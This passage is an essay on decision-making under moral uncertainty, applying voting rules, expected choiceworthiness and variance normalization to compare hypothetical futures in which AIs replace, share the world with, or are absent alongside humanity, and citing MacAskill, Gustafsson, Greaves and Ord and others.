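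The first part of this reply is fair, but it leaves open how to group theories. For the Successor world, the grouping determines whether the threshold is 50% or 25%.

### Following the likeliest option

A different method, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be right. The person with 40% credence in the impartial view and 20% in each loyalist view now chooses the Human-only world, because it has a 60% chance of being best. The threshold for choosing the Successor world returns to 50%, however finely we divide the loyalist views. The Shared world cannot be chosen from the five, since no view ranks it first.

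But the result can now depend on how we divide the options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. Suppose p is 60%, split equally between total and average utilitarianism. A total utilitarian might prefer a Successor world with as many AIs as possible, and an average utilitarian one with fewer, happier AIs. If we list these as two worlds, each has a 30% chance of being best, and the Human-only world wins with 40%.

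My Favourite Option can also go round in circles. Imagine someone who divides her credence equally among three views:

- An impartial view that ranks the Successor world first, the Shared world second and the Human-only world third.
- A loyalist view that also values AI lives, and ranks the Shared world first, the Human-only world second and the Successor world third.
- A proud loyalist view on which humanity should either run its own affairs or bow out, so that the Human-only world is first, the Successor world second and the Shared world third.

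Two of these views favour the Successor world over the Shared world, two favour the Shared world over the Human-only world, and two favour the Human-only world over the Successor world. If she could swap one world for another with a small loss that every view counts as bad, she would keep swapping until she was back where she started, with three small losses and no gain. Philosophers call this a value pump. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that people with circular preferences must fall for such schemes, while Gustafsson thinks a little foresight about later choices is enough to rebut their answer.

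### The Borda rule

Both methods use only each theory's top-ranked option. MacAskill and colleagues use the case of Julia to show why this can be a mistake. Julia is a judge who is very confident that the defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him.

| Julia's credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Convict | Retrial | Acquit |
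| 34% | Retrial | Acquit | Convict |
| 31% | Acquit | Retrial | Convict |

My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both imply that she should convict. But she is 65% confident that convicting is the worst thing she could do, and certain that a retrial is at least second best, so a retrial seems much more sensible.

The Borda rule, which comes from voting theory, gets this right. On each theory, an option's score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and ties count for nothing. We multiply each score by the person's credence in the theory and add up the results. For the five worlds, the scores before weighting are:

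| World | Impartial | Mild loyalist | Indifferent loyalist | Hostile loyalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor world | 4 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Shared world | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human-only world | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty world | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Suffering world | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

With the indifferent loyalist, the Successor world's weighted score is 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1. The Human-only world scores 4 − 4p, and the Shared world scores 2 whatever p is. The Human-only world comes first when p is below 50%, the Shared world when p is between 50% and 60%, and the Successor world when p is above 60%. The Successor world scores higher than the Human-only world when p is above 5/9, or about 56%.

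With a hostile loyalist, the Successor world's two thresholds rise to 60% and about 67%, and the Successor world falls below the Empty world if p is under 25%. With a mild loyalist, both thresholds drop to 50%, and the top three worlds tie when p is exactly 50%.

That tie may seem wrong, since no view ranks the Shared world last of the three. MacAskill and colleagues accept such ties. They think favouring the middle option would be like being risk-averse, and they see no more reason for risk aversion here than in other decisions under moral uncertainty.

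They also prefer the Borda rule because, with this rule, becoming more confident in a theory can't lead us to an option that the theory ranks lower. That can happen with any voting rule that always picks an option that beats every other option head-to-head, whenever such an option exists.

### Why is it so easy to reach the top?

All of these methods can put the Successor world first when p is only modestly above 50%, and My Favourite Theory can at an even lower p if we split up the loyalists. None of them accounts for the Shared world being almost as good as the Successor world on the impartial view. Going from the Human-only world to the Shared world adds 98 points on that view, and going from the Shared world to the Successor world adds only one, but the Borda rule counts each as a gain of 2. For the indifferent loyalist, the rule counts replacing the Shared world with the Successor world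 as a loss of 3, so the two worlds tie when 2p = 3(1 − p), which gives the threshold of 60%. The threshold would be the same if the Shared world scored 50 or 99.999 on the impartial view.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this insensitivity to stakes with the example of Susan, who is evenly split over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One option is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. She is certain that the third option is wrong, but it still seems like the one to choose, because it avoids the risk of doing something terrible. Similarly, the Shared world is certain not to be the best of the five, but it is close to the best on every view in the table.

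Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that we can't say the stakes are higher on one theory than on another unless we can compare their units. Gustafsson notes that moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their evaluations with those of other theories. If each impartial point were worth a thousand loyalist points, losing one impartial point would outweigh gaining 90 loyalist points.

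This is a good reply to anyone who reads across the columns as if the numbers had a common unit. But ignoring the size of the differences also discards what we know within each column. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule only for theories that rank options without specifying the distances between them, and they think we should use those distances when a theory provides them. The Borda rule's thresholds are therefore most relevant to a loyalist who is sure that the Human-only world is better than the Shared world, and the Shared world better than the Successor world, but who can't say by how much.

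### Changing the list

Borda scores, like ranks, depend on which options are on the list. With the indifferent loyalist, the Successor world comes first if p is above 60%. If we split the Empty world into two equally bad worlds, one of bare rock and one full of unconscious machines, that threshold rises to 67%. If we instead split the Shared world into two equally good versions, the threshold falls to 57%.

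MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a runaway train. Sophie can do nothing, push a large man onto the track, or flick a switch that diverts the train so that it kills one person instead of five. Given her credences, the Borda rule favours flicking the switch. But if the switch can move either left or right, with the same result, the rule favours doing nothing.

They solve this by giving every option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1, and summing the sizes of the options above and below instead of counting them. When we split the Empty world in two, we also split its size, so the threshold stays at 60%.

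This works if we already know the sizes. Making all five worlds the same size is convenient but arbitrary. If the Empty world took up half the space and the other four an eighth each, the Successor world would need p above 75%. It is hard to say what would make one set of sizes correct. Gustafsson discusses a related method that needs the same repair and calls the repair an ad hoc addition.

Removing options can also change the ranking. Suppose p is 55%, the loyalist is indifferent, and all five worlds are equal in size. The Shared world then comes first, the Human-only world second and the Successor world third. If we learn that the Empty and Suffering worlds are impossible and remove them, the Successor world moves to first place. This seems bizarre, because nobody would have chosen either of the removed worlds.

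MacAskill and colleagues aren't sure how serious such reversals are. They could avoid them by scoring each option against every conceivable option, but then nobody would know the scores. They tentatively prefer to consider only the options a person actually has. In elections, such reversals give people a reason to vote dishonestly. That particular worry doesn't carry over, because a moral theory's ranking follows from what the theory claims.

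### Gustafsson's change of mind

Gustafsson no longer defends My Favourite Theory. He now objects that it can lead people to follow plans that are worse in expectation on every theory they find at all plausible. His examples use abstract outcomes, but they also work with the five worlds.

Suppose someone is evenly split between the impartial view and the indifferent loyalist view. She is about to read an argument and then choose one of the five worlds. The argument will make her 70% confident in one of the views, and she thinks it is equally likely to favour either. Whether she follows My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option or the Borda rule, she will choose the Successor world if the argument favours the impartial view and the Human-only world if it favours the loyalist view.

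Given her credences, if the impartial view is true, there is a 70% chance that the argument will favour it, so her plan's expected score on that view is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3. If the loyalist view is true, there is also a 70% chance that she will choose the Human-only world, so the expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. If she planned to choose the Shared world whatever she read, she would score 99 on the impartial view and 90 on the loyalist view. The plan she follows is therefore much worse on both views.

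This objection is stronger than the earlier complaint about stakes because it relies only on comparisons within each view, 70.3 with 99 on one and 70 with 90 on the other. A defender of My Favourite Theory therefore can't dismiss it by saying that impartial points and loyalist points are different units.

She could avoid the problem by deciding on the Shared world in advance and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then ignore new moral evidence. He also sees no reason why her earlier beliefs should bind her once she knows more.

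He argues that every method that avoids comparing the sizes of differences across theories has this problem or an equally serious one. He therefore thinks the best approach may be to choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. That requires an exchange rate between theories, and he suspects that any such rate would be arbitrary. But even an arbitrary rate, if it stays the same, prevents one from choosing plans that are worse on every theory. Alternatively, he leaves open that it is irrational to be uncertain between moral theories at all, though he admits that this isn't very helpful to people who are uncertain.

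## Where does maximizing expected choiceworthiness put successor worlds?

The averaging that Gustafsson ended up leaning towards has a name, maximizing expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues recommend it whenever we can compare the sizes of differences across theories. The formula is

EC(A) = P(T₁) × C₁(A) + P(T₂) × C₂(A) + …

where P(T₁) is your credence in the first theory, C₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, and so on for every theory you take seriously. With only the impartial and loyalist views, a world's expected choiceworthiness is p times its impartial score plus 1 − p times its loyalist score.

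The method often favours compromises. In an example from MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), Susan is a doctor with one vial of a drug and three patients, a man and two chimpanzees. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters as much as ours and that it doesn't matter at all. Giving the whole vial to the chimpanzees is worth 200 if their welfare matters and 0 if it doesn't, which averages 100. Curing only the man does no better. If she splits the drug, the man recovers almost completely and the chimpanzees recover halfway, which is worth 199 if their welfare matters and 99 if it doesn't. That averages 149, so she should split it. The Shared world is a similar compromise.

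MacAskill and colleagues defend maximizing expected choiceworthiness by analogy with uncertainty about facts. The standard advice there is to weight each outcome by its probability, and they see no reason to treat moral propositions differently. Assigning a probability to utilitarianism makes sense even if moral truths are necessary, because people can be uncertain about necessary truths. The digits of π are necessary, but if you haven't worked out the thousandth digit, it is sensible to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. MacAskill and colleagues also describe Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person but isn't sure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether she is missing a fact about what chickens experience or a moral truth about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different methods, she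 might have to find out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

### Finding an exchange rate

Every outcome of the bet on π pays in dollars, but moral theories don't come with a shared unit. The impartial scores of 100 for the Successor world and 1 for the Human-only world only show how large the gaps between worlds are relative to one another. We could have written 1,000 and 10 without changing the view, but if we left the loyalist scores alone, the averages would change. To use the formula, we need an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how large a difference is on one theory relative to a difference on another. Some philosophers think no such claim is ever true, because nothing in either theory could make it true.

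MacAskill and colleagues reply that we make these comparisons all the time. It makes sense to say that someone used to find stealing from big corporations mildly wrong and now finds it outrageous, or that killing animals is far worse if they have rights than if they don't. They suggest that the strength of a reason is a real quantity, a bit like mass, and that two theories can assign different amounts of it to the same act. This explains what would make an exchange rate correct, but not how to find the correct one. To find it, they rely on intuitions about cases and on general arguments, as people do elsewhere in ethics.

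Intuitions can sometimes narrow the rate down. Peter Singer argues that failing to give much of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that a donation of about $3,200 saves a child's life. They think it would be clearly wrong to keep that money if spending it would raise a drowning child's chance of living by even 10 percentage points. They are much less sure if it would raise the chance by only 1 point. So giving the money matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping it matters if he is wrong, but perhaps not a hundred times as much. Someone with 10% credence in Singer's view should therefore give, and someone with less than 1% may not need to. It is harder to think of a comparable example when the choice involves the end of humanity.

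Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison* that whether we can justify a rate may depend on where our uncertainty comes from. One of his characters, Extani, is unsure whether to eat fish because he can't decide whether to trust the philosopher W. D. Ross or Peter Singer. Even if each had left him a table of values, he couldn't convert one into the other. Another character, Inti, is unsure because her own intuitions conflict. If animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and missing out on it at −1. If animal suffering matters as much as ours, eating the fish is −6, but missing out is still −1 because her disappointment is just as bad either way. She uses the same unit in both cases, so she can average the values without converting them. With her credence evenly split, eating averages −2.5 and abstaining averages −1.

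Someone who has read Shiller and Williams and doesn't know which to believe is in Extani's position. Someone who is herself drawn to both views has a better chance of finding a rate for comparing them. She might also give some credence to a mixed view, on which AI welfare and humanity's survival both matter, and use its rate. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who isn't sure whether pleasure, accomplishment or both matter, but knows how he would weigh them if both did. They think he can reasonably use those weights to compare a view that values only pleasure with one that values only accomplishment. Their other character, Beth, can't do this because she thinks pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable even if both mattered.

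### If the best worlds count equally

One simple exchange rate assumes that the gap between the Empty world and the favourite world is the same size on both views. We can call this the best-world scale. The table of scores already has this form, since each view's favourite gets 100 and the Empty world gets 0. With the indifferent loyalist, the averages are:

- Successor world: 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p
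- Shared world: 99p + 90(1 − p) = 90 + 9p
- Human-only world: p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 99p
- Empty world: 0
- Suffering world: −100

The Successor world passes the Human-only world when 100p > 100 − 99p, which means p > 100/199, or about 50%. It passes the Shared world when 100p > 90 + 9p, which means p > 90/91, or about 99%. The Human-only world comes first only if p is below about 9%, and the Shared world comes first between about 9% and 99%. At p = 0.5, the Shared world scores 94.5, the Human-only world 50.5 and the Successor world 50.

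The Borda rule put the Successor world first at any p above 60%. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness puts it first only if the odds in favour of the impartial view are more than 90 to 1. The threshold is this high because choosing the Shared world loses only one point if the impartial view is true, while choosing the Successor world loses 90 if the loyalist view is true.

This also solves the problem that made Gustafsson give up My Favourite Theory. The person about to read an argument that would leave them 70% confident in one view or the other now chooses the Shared world in either case.

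With the mild loyalist, the Successor world's average is 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p, where p is the credence in the impartial view. It passes the Human-only world when p is about 45% and the Shared world when p is 98.6%. With the hostile loyalist, the average is 100p − 20(1 − p), or 120p − 20, and the two thresholds are about 55% and 99.1%. In this case, if p is below one-sixth, the Successor world also falls below the Empty world and ranks fourth of the five.

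### If the Human-only world counts equally

Another natural rate assumes that both views agree about how much better the Human-only world is than the Empty world. On this human-world scale, the Human-only world's single impartial point is worth 100 loyalist points, so we multiply all the impartial scores by 100. With the indifferent loyalist, the top three worlds average:

- Successor world: 10,000p
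- Shared world: 9,900p + 90(1 − p) = 90 + 9,810p
- Human-only world: 100p + 100(1 − p) = 100

The Successor world now ranks above the Human-only world when p is above 1%, and above the Shared world when 190p > 90, or when p is above about 47%. At p = 50%, the Successor world scores 5,000 points, the Shared world 4,995 and the Human-only world 100.

The table below shows how much credence in the impartial view the Successor world needs in order to pass each of the other worlds.

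| Scale and world to pass | Mild loyalist | Indifferent loyalist | Hostile loyalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-world scale: Empty | none | any above 0 | 16.7% |
| Best-world scale: Human-only | 44.7% | 50.3% | 54.8% |
| Best-world scale: Shared | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Human-world scale: Empty | none | any above 0 | 0.2% |
| Human-world scale: Human-only | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Human-world scale: Shared | 41.2% | 47.4% | 52.4% |

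What the loyalist thinks of AI lives makes little difference, except in the comparison with the Empty world. The exchange rate matters far more.

The best-world scale faces good objections. MacAskill and colleagues compare two utilitarians, one who counts only humans and one who counts all sentient creatures, with each animal counting half as much as a human. If both value each human at 1, a world of 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 to the first and 500 to the second. If we instead require the world to be worth 100 on both views, the 100 humans are worth only 20 on the wider view. Someone who began to care about animals would then have to care much less about people, which seems a strange requirement. The best-world scale imposes the same requirement with AIs in place of animals.

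It also makes moral weights depend on how large we think the universe is. If we hold fixed the value that an uncapped view assigns to the best future, discovering that the universe is much larger makes each good life count for less than a billionth of what it did before on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is absurd for a view to lose nearly all its influence over everyday choices because the universe turned out to be big.

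The human-world scale has a different weakness. A loyalist values humanity's survival as well as human welfare, so if she and the impartial utilitarian agree about the welfare, the Human-only world should be worth more to her than to him. Suppose survival adds nine times as much value for her as the welfare does. Then 100 loyalist points equal 10 impartial points, and we should multiply the impartial scores by 10 instead of 100. The Successor world would pass the Human-only world at about 9% credence in the impartial view and the Shared world at 90%.

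The right rate may also depend on why someone finds the impartial view plausible. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Sophie has always thought her family's welfare matters more than that of strangers. She could become impartial by deciding that family ties add nothing, so that her relatives matter only as much as strangers did, or by deciding to treat everyone as family, so that strangers matter as much as her relatives did. She would rank every option the same way in either case, but more would be at stake in the second. Similarly, a loyalist might come to think that her attachment to humanity was a prejudice, or she might come to feel the same attachment to AIs. The second change gives the Successor world much more weight against her remaining credence in loyalism.

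### How small a credence can decide?

Suppose the Successor world is R times as good as the Human-only world on the impartial view, and both views agree that the Human-only world is worth 1. If the other view is the indifferent loyalist's, the Successor world averages Rp and the Human-only world averages 1, so the Successor world wins when p > 1/R. R is 100 in the table of scores, but it could easily be much larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the affectable universe contains 20 billion galaxies. If humans filled only the Milky Way and AIs would otherwise fill every galaxy, R would be at least 20 billion, and any credence above one in 20 billion would be enough to prefer the Successor world. Letting a theory with such a tiny credence decide the ranking because its stakes are enormous is called fanaticism.

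In the comparison with the Shared world, if humans are half as efficient as AIs, keeping humanity loses 1 unit on the impartial view and gains 0.9 on the loyalist view. The Successor world then wins only if p > 0.9(1 − p), or p above 47%, whether R is 100 or 20 billion. If humans were only a thousandth as efficient as AIs, keeping them would lose 999 units on the impartial view, and the threshold would fall below 0.1%. But a larger universe by itself strengthens only the case for creating the AIs, not the case for losing the humans.

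*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) shows that averaging across theories often favours the total view, the theory of value behind total utilitarianism. The paper compares it with average views, views on which extra lives add less and less value, and views that count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the total view grow without limit. When the other views conflict with it about, say, settling space, the loss on those views from following the total view stays below a fixed limit. So if the exchange rate between theories is fixed, the total view eventually determines the ranking, given any credence in it above zero.

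Greaves and Ord also estimate how little credence the total view needs to prevail. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people each century, and that everyone alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total view favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only present people opposes it, so the sacrifice comes out ahead if one's credence in the total view is more than about 1% of one's credence in the other view. For settling 100,000 planets, if doing so lowers everyone's quality of life by 10% for a century, the ratio is 100 million. These figures assume that both views agree on the value of benefits to people who already exist. Greaves and Ord write that "all bets are off" if we instead try to give the theories equal influence.

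In both of their examples, the total view favours humanity's survival and expansion. The same arithmetic favours the Successor world over the Human-only world if AI lives count equally. A rival view can counter this only if its objection also grows without limit as the population grows. The indifferent loyalist's objection doesn't grow, because on that view losing humanity is no worse if a trillion AIs replace us than if a billion do. A hostile loyalist's objection could grow if each additional galaxy of AIs counted as a further insult to humanity, but that would make an already harsh view even harder to believe.

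The quality of the AIs' lives matters too. On some views, adding a good life improves the world only if the life is better than some critical level. Greaves and Ord show that we can combine such views by averaging their critical levels, weighted by credence. A person with 40% credence in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and 10% in a view with a critical level of 10 should choose as if she had 50% credence in a single view with a critical level of 2. If the AIs' lives were good but below the average level, a vast number of them would count as a vast loss, which could put the Successor world near the bottom of the ranking. If their lives were just above it, enough of them would still outweigh any flourishing human civilization. Many people find that conclusion repugnant, and some may take it as evidence against averaging.

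MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar complaint from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If a unit of total happiness is worth as much as a unit of average happiness, we should adopt the policy unless we are more than 99.9999999916% confident that only the average matters. Hedden thinks this is crazy. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we wouldn't accept the same complaint about a factual hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the blast might ignite the atmosphere and destroy the planet. It would have been absurd to conclude that destroying the planet must not be so bad because Teller's hypothesis would otherwise dominate the decision.

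### Extreme loyalists

A sufficiently extreme loyalist view can reverse this result. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain of utilitarianism, which clearly favours lying, but has a tiny credence in an absolutist view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If we score the lie at minus infinity on the absolutist view, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, however small Doug's credence in that view, so he should not lie. The same would happen to the Successor world if a strict loyalist view scored it at minus infinity.

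Large finite numbers have much the same effect. Suppose again that the Human-only world is worth 1, and that someone has 98.9% credence in the indifferent loyalist view, 1% in an impartial view with R at 20 billion, and 0.1% in a near-absolute loyalist view on which replacing the Human-only world with the Successor world would be a loss of one trillion. The impartial view contributes about 200 million in favour of the Successor world and the near-absolute view contributes one billion against it, so the Human-only world ranks higher. If the near-absolute loss were 100 billion instead, that view would contribute only 100 million against the Successor world, which would then rank higher. The indifferent loyalist view, which has nearly all of the person's credence, contributes less than 1 in either case.

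Fanaticism therefore favours whichever extreme view has the largest product of credence and stakes, which need not be a view that favours the Successor world. The impartial figure is arguably better supported, because it comes from counting galaxies, while the trillion is arbitrary. That is a reason to give the near-absolute view less credence, but very large stakes can make up for a very small credence.

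MacAskill and colleagues point out that for almost any act, we should have some credence in a view on which it is infinitely right and some in a view on which it is infinitely wrong. The act's expected choiceworthiness is then undefined, which, they say, "simply breaks" the method. We could instead choose the option with the highest probability of infinite value minus its probability of infinite disvalue. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that we would then accept a near certainty of enormous suffering for a tiny chance of infinite value, even when we could have an astronomical but finite amount of good for sure.

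### Capped and uncapped views

Capping value is the usual way to keep stakes from growing without limit, but someone who thinks there may be a cap still has to compare capped views with uncapped ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare their three versions of utilitarianism, again giving each one-third credence, and add the worst feasible future to the scale.

| Future | No cap | Only good capped | Good and bad capped |
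|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

They consider a cautious plan and an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

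If extinction and the best feasible future are equally far apart on every view, we can average the columns without rescaling them. If we also treat near-best as best and dystopia as the worst feasible future, the cautious plan averages about 0.5 and the ambitious plan about −333. The ambitious plan is far worse than extinction because it has a 10% chance of losing 10,000.

But we could line up the columns differently. Suffering adds up without limit on both the uncapped view and the view that caps only the good, so we might expect the worst future to be equally bad on both. To make those two scores match, we multiply the uncapped column by 10,000. The two capped views have the same ceiling on the good, so they can stay as they are. The cautious plan now averages about 170 and the ambitious plan about 1,700. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try giving each view the same spread, which makes the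 plans look about equally good, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

They conclude that the gap between extinction and the best future is probably larger on uncapped views than on capped ones, so uncapped views should have more influence over choices among good futures. They also mention a way to resist this conclusion. Before learning anything about our universe, someone with an uncapped view would most want influence in worlds where far more value could be created than in ours, perhaps infinitely more. If we allocated influence on that basis, uncapped views would have very little in our world.

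A cap also affects the five worlds unevenly. Suppose someone moves half of their credence in the impartial view to a capped version that scores the Human-only world at 80 instead of 1. On the best-world scale, the p at which the Successor world overtakes the Human-only world rises from 50% to about 63%. If the scale instead gives the Human-only world the same value under every view, that threshold rises from 1% to about 2%.

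### Can we avoid fanaticism?

That last figure illustrates Baker's main objection to caps. A cap stops fanaticism only if it applies to every theory we give any credence to, since even a small credence in an uncapped theory can dominate the average. It also seems reasonable to take uncapped theories seriously. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from our choice, and that each additional orphan's well-being matters just as much as the others'.

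Caps have problems of their own. If the cap applies to the value of the whole universe, and there are many alien civilizations, our actions change the total so little that a capped view behaves almost exactly like an uncapped one. If the cap applies only to the difference we make, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the result depends heavily on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it caps them separately, and a good civilization around one star gets halfway to the limit. A single star's worth of bad lives could then keep a civilization spread across all 10²² stars in the affectable universe below half of the possible value. On such a view, a Successor world would have to be almost entirely free of misery to score well.

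Another option is to accept fanaticism, as *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing* does, though it acknowledges that few philosophers agree. Some who reject fanaticism would ignore sufficiently small probabilities. They would ignore a one-in-20-billion credence in the impartial view, but not a 5% credence, which is well above the 1% threshold on the human-world scale.

We might also give extreme theories no credence. MacAskill and colleagues think this would be overconfident, since we can imagine evidence that would change our minds, such as all our intellectual peers coming to believe in absolutism after careful thought. Their main reply is that fanaticism is a problem for decisions under any kind of uncertainty, and that whatever solves it for factual uncertainty will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker doubts this. For instance, a person may be entitled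 to cap her own preferences without being entitled to cap what other moral theories imply.

MacAskill and colleagues suggest that an absolutist view may only rank options, without measuring how much worse one is than another. If so, we could give it Borda scores. A strict loyalist could then still rank the Successor world below every world with humans in it, without overriding every other view. But this doesn't solve the problem of the near-absolute loyalist or the uncapped utilitarian, since both specify how large the differences are.

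Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that swamping and the problem of comparing theories both arise because we ask how much value a theory gives each option. He proposes asking instead how much we would want the option if the theory were true. Few people would want the Successor world 20 billion times as much as the Human-only world, even supposing that the impartial view was correct, so the stakes would shrink. A utilitarian could reply that this only shows how poorly our desires respond to large numbers, and that distant famines matter no less because someone is indifferent to them.

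The remaining proposals change how much influence each view has. We could use a bargaining procedure instead of averaging the views, or rescale them so that each has the same spread of scores. Baker thinks rescaling prevents fanaticism, but only by making the method insensitive to the stakes, which were the reason for averaging.

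## What changes when both views are given the same spread?

The best-world and human-world scales gave very different thresholds for the Successor world, with no obvious way to choose between them. Another approach is to work out the exchange rate from the scores themselves. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, start from a principle of equal say, which holds that two theories should have equal influence over a person's choices if she has equal credence in them.

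They use total and average utilitarianism to illustrate the problem. Suppose the two theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with only one person. Total utilitarianism then settles almost every real choice about population, because the real world has billions of people. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism settles almost every choice, so neither assumption seems neutral.

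### Range or variance?

The simplest way to equalize influence is range normalization, which makes the gap between the best and worst options the same size on every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject it because of cases like the following. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permitted or forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying to him.

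On the absolutist theory, lying takes Sophie from the top of the scale to the bottom. Range normalization therefore treats the lie as about as bad as condemning ten billion people to agony would be on the utilitarian theory. Her 1% credence in absolutism is enough to forbid the lie, and 0.000001% would be too.

Variance normalization gives both theories' scores the same standard deviation (the square root of their average squared distance from the mean) instead of the same range from lowest to highest. The absolutist theory puts every act at one end of its range or the other, so its standard deviation is large compared with its range. The utilitarian theory places most options close together and only a few at the extremes, so its standard deviation is small compared with its range. Equalizing the standard deviations therefore gives absolutism less influence than equalizing the ranges does.

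But it may not reduce it enough to help Sophie. A forbidden act is at least two standard deviations worse than a permitted one, however many acts the absolutist theory forbids. If the lie would save four people, Sophie should tell it only if the standard deviation on the utilitarian theory is below about 200 lives. Even a combined weight of one in a quadrillion on the ten-billion-life extremes raises that standard deviation above 300.

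Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two more general arguments for variance. One starts from the fact that a theory on which all options are equally good can't affect any choice, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. If we treat the five worlds' scores as the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space, the straight-line distance from that point to the nearest point whose coordinates are all equal is proportional to the standard deviation. They admit that this isn't conclusive, because other definitions of distance lead to other methods, including range normalization.

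Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we add a tiny amount of credence to one theory without knowing how the rest is divided. The chance that this tips the choice between two options is proportional to the gap between them on that theory. If it does, the improvement by that theory's standards equals the gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and equalizing it across theories means equalizing their variances. If we cared only about the chance of tipping the choice, we would equalize the average gap instead, but they think it is more natural to count the size of the improvement too.

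### The calculation for the five worlds

To normalize a view, we subtract its mean from each score and divide by its standard deviation. We then multiply the results by the person's credence in each view and add them up:

N(A) = p × (I(A) − mean of I) / σ(I) + (1 − p) × (L(A) − mean of L) / σ(L)

Here I(A) and L(A) are world A's impartial and loyalist scores, and σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the five worlds have equal weight. The impartial scores of 100, 99, 1, 0 and −100 have a mean of 20, so their differences from it are 80, 79, −19, −20 and −120. The squares of these differences average 5,560, which gives a standard deviation of 74.6. The indifferent loyalist's scores have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 72.8.

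| World | Impartial | Indifferent loyalist | Total at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor world | 1.07 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| Shared world | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Human-only world | −0.25 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Empty world | −0.27 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Suffering world | −1.61 | −1.62 | −1.62 |

Replacing the Human-only world with the Successor world gains 99/74.6, or 1.33, on the impartial view and loses 100/72.8, or 1.37, on the loyalist view. The Successor world therefore ranks higher if p is above about 51%. Replacing the Shared world with the Successor world gains only 0.013 on the impartial view and loses 1.24 on the loyalist view, so the Successor world ranks above the Shared world only if p is above about 99%.

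For all three loyalists, the thresholds are almost the same as on the best-world scale, because each loyalist's standard deviation happens to be close to the impartial view's. The main difference is in how the method treats extreme views. With five equally weighted worlds, no world can be more than two standard deviations from the mean. The near-absolute loyalist thinks replacing the Human-only world with the Successor world would be a loss of one trillion, but after normalization this loss is only about 2.5 standard deviations. A 0.1% credence in that view therefore contributes just 0.0025 to the comparison and no longer dominates it.

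### If the Suffering world is much worse

A total utilitarian might think a universe of misery is far worse than a universe of happy AIs is good. If we change the impartial score of the Suffering world from −100 to −10,000 and leave every other score alone, the mean of the impartial scores falls to −1,960 and their standard deviation rises to 4,020. The impartial view's 99-point preference for the Successor world over the Human-only world is now only 0.025 standard deviations, while the loyalist's opposite preference is still 1.37.

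As a result, the Successor world ranks above the Human-only world only if p is above 98%, and above the Shared world only if p is above 99.98%. The Human-only world now ranks first whenever p is below 85%, although nobody's view of these three worlds has changed.

This happens because the two views now differ on how bad the Suffering world is. If its score is −10,000 under both views, the threshold for passing the Human-only world returns to about 50%. If its score is −10,000 only under the loyalist's view, the threshold falls to about 2%. So the lower the score a view gives extreme suffering, the less influence that view has over choices among the other worlds.

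Both views already rank the Suffering world last, so the impartial view's extra influence against that world makes no difference there. This counts against one possible defense of variance normalization, which is that the impartial view's influence has gone toward avoiding the Suffering world.

We could instead give the Suffering world less weight when calculating the mean and variance. In the table below, its impartial score stays at −10,000 and the other four worlds share the remaining weight equally. Each percentage is the value of p at which the first world passes the second.

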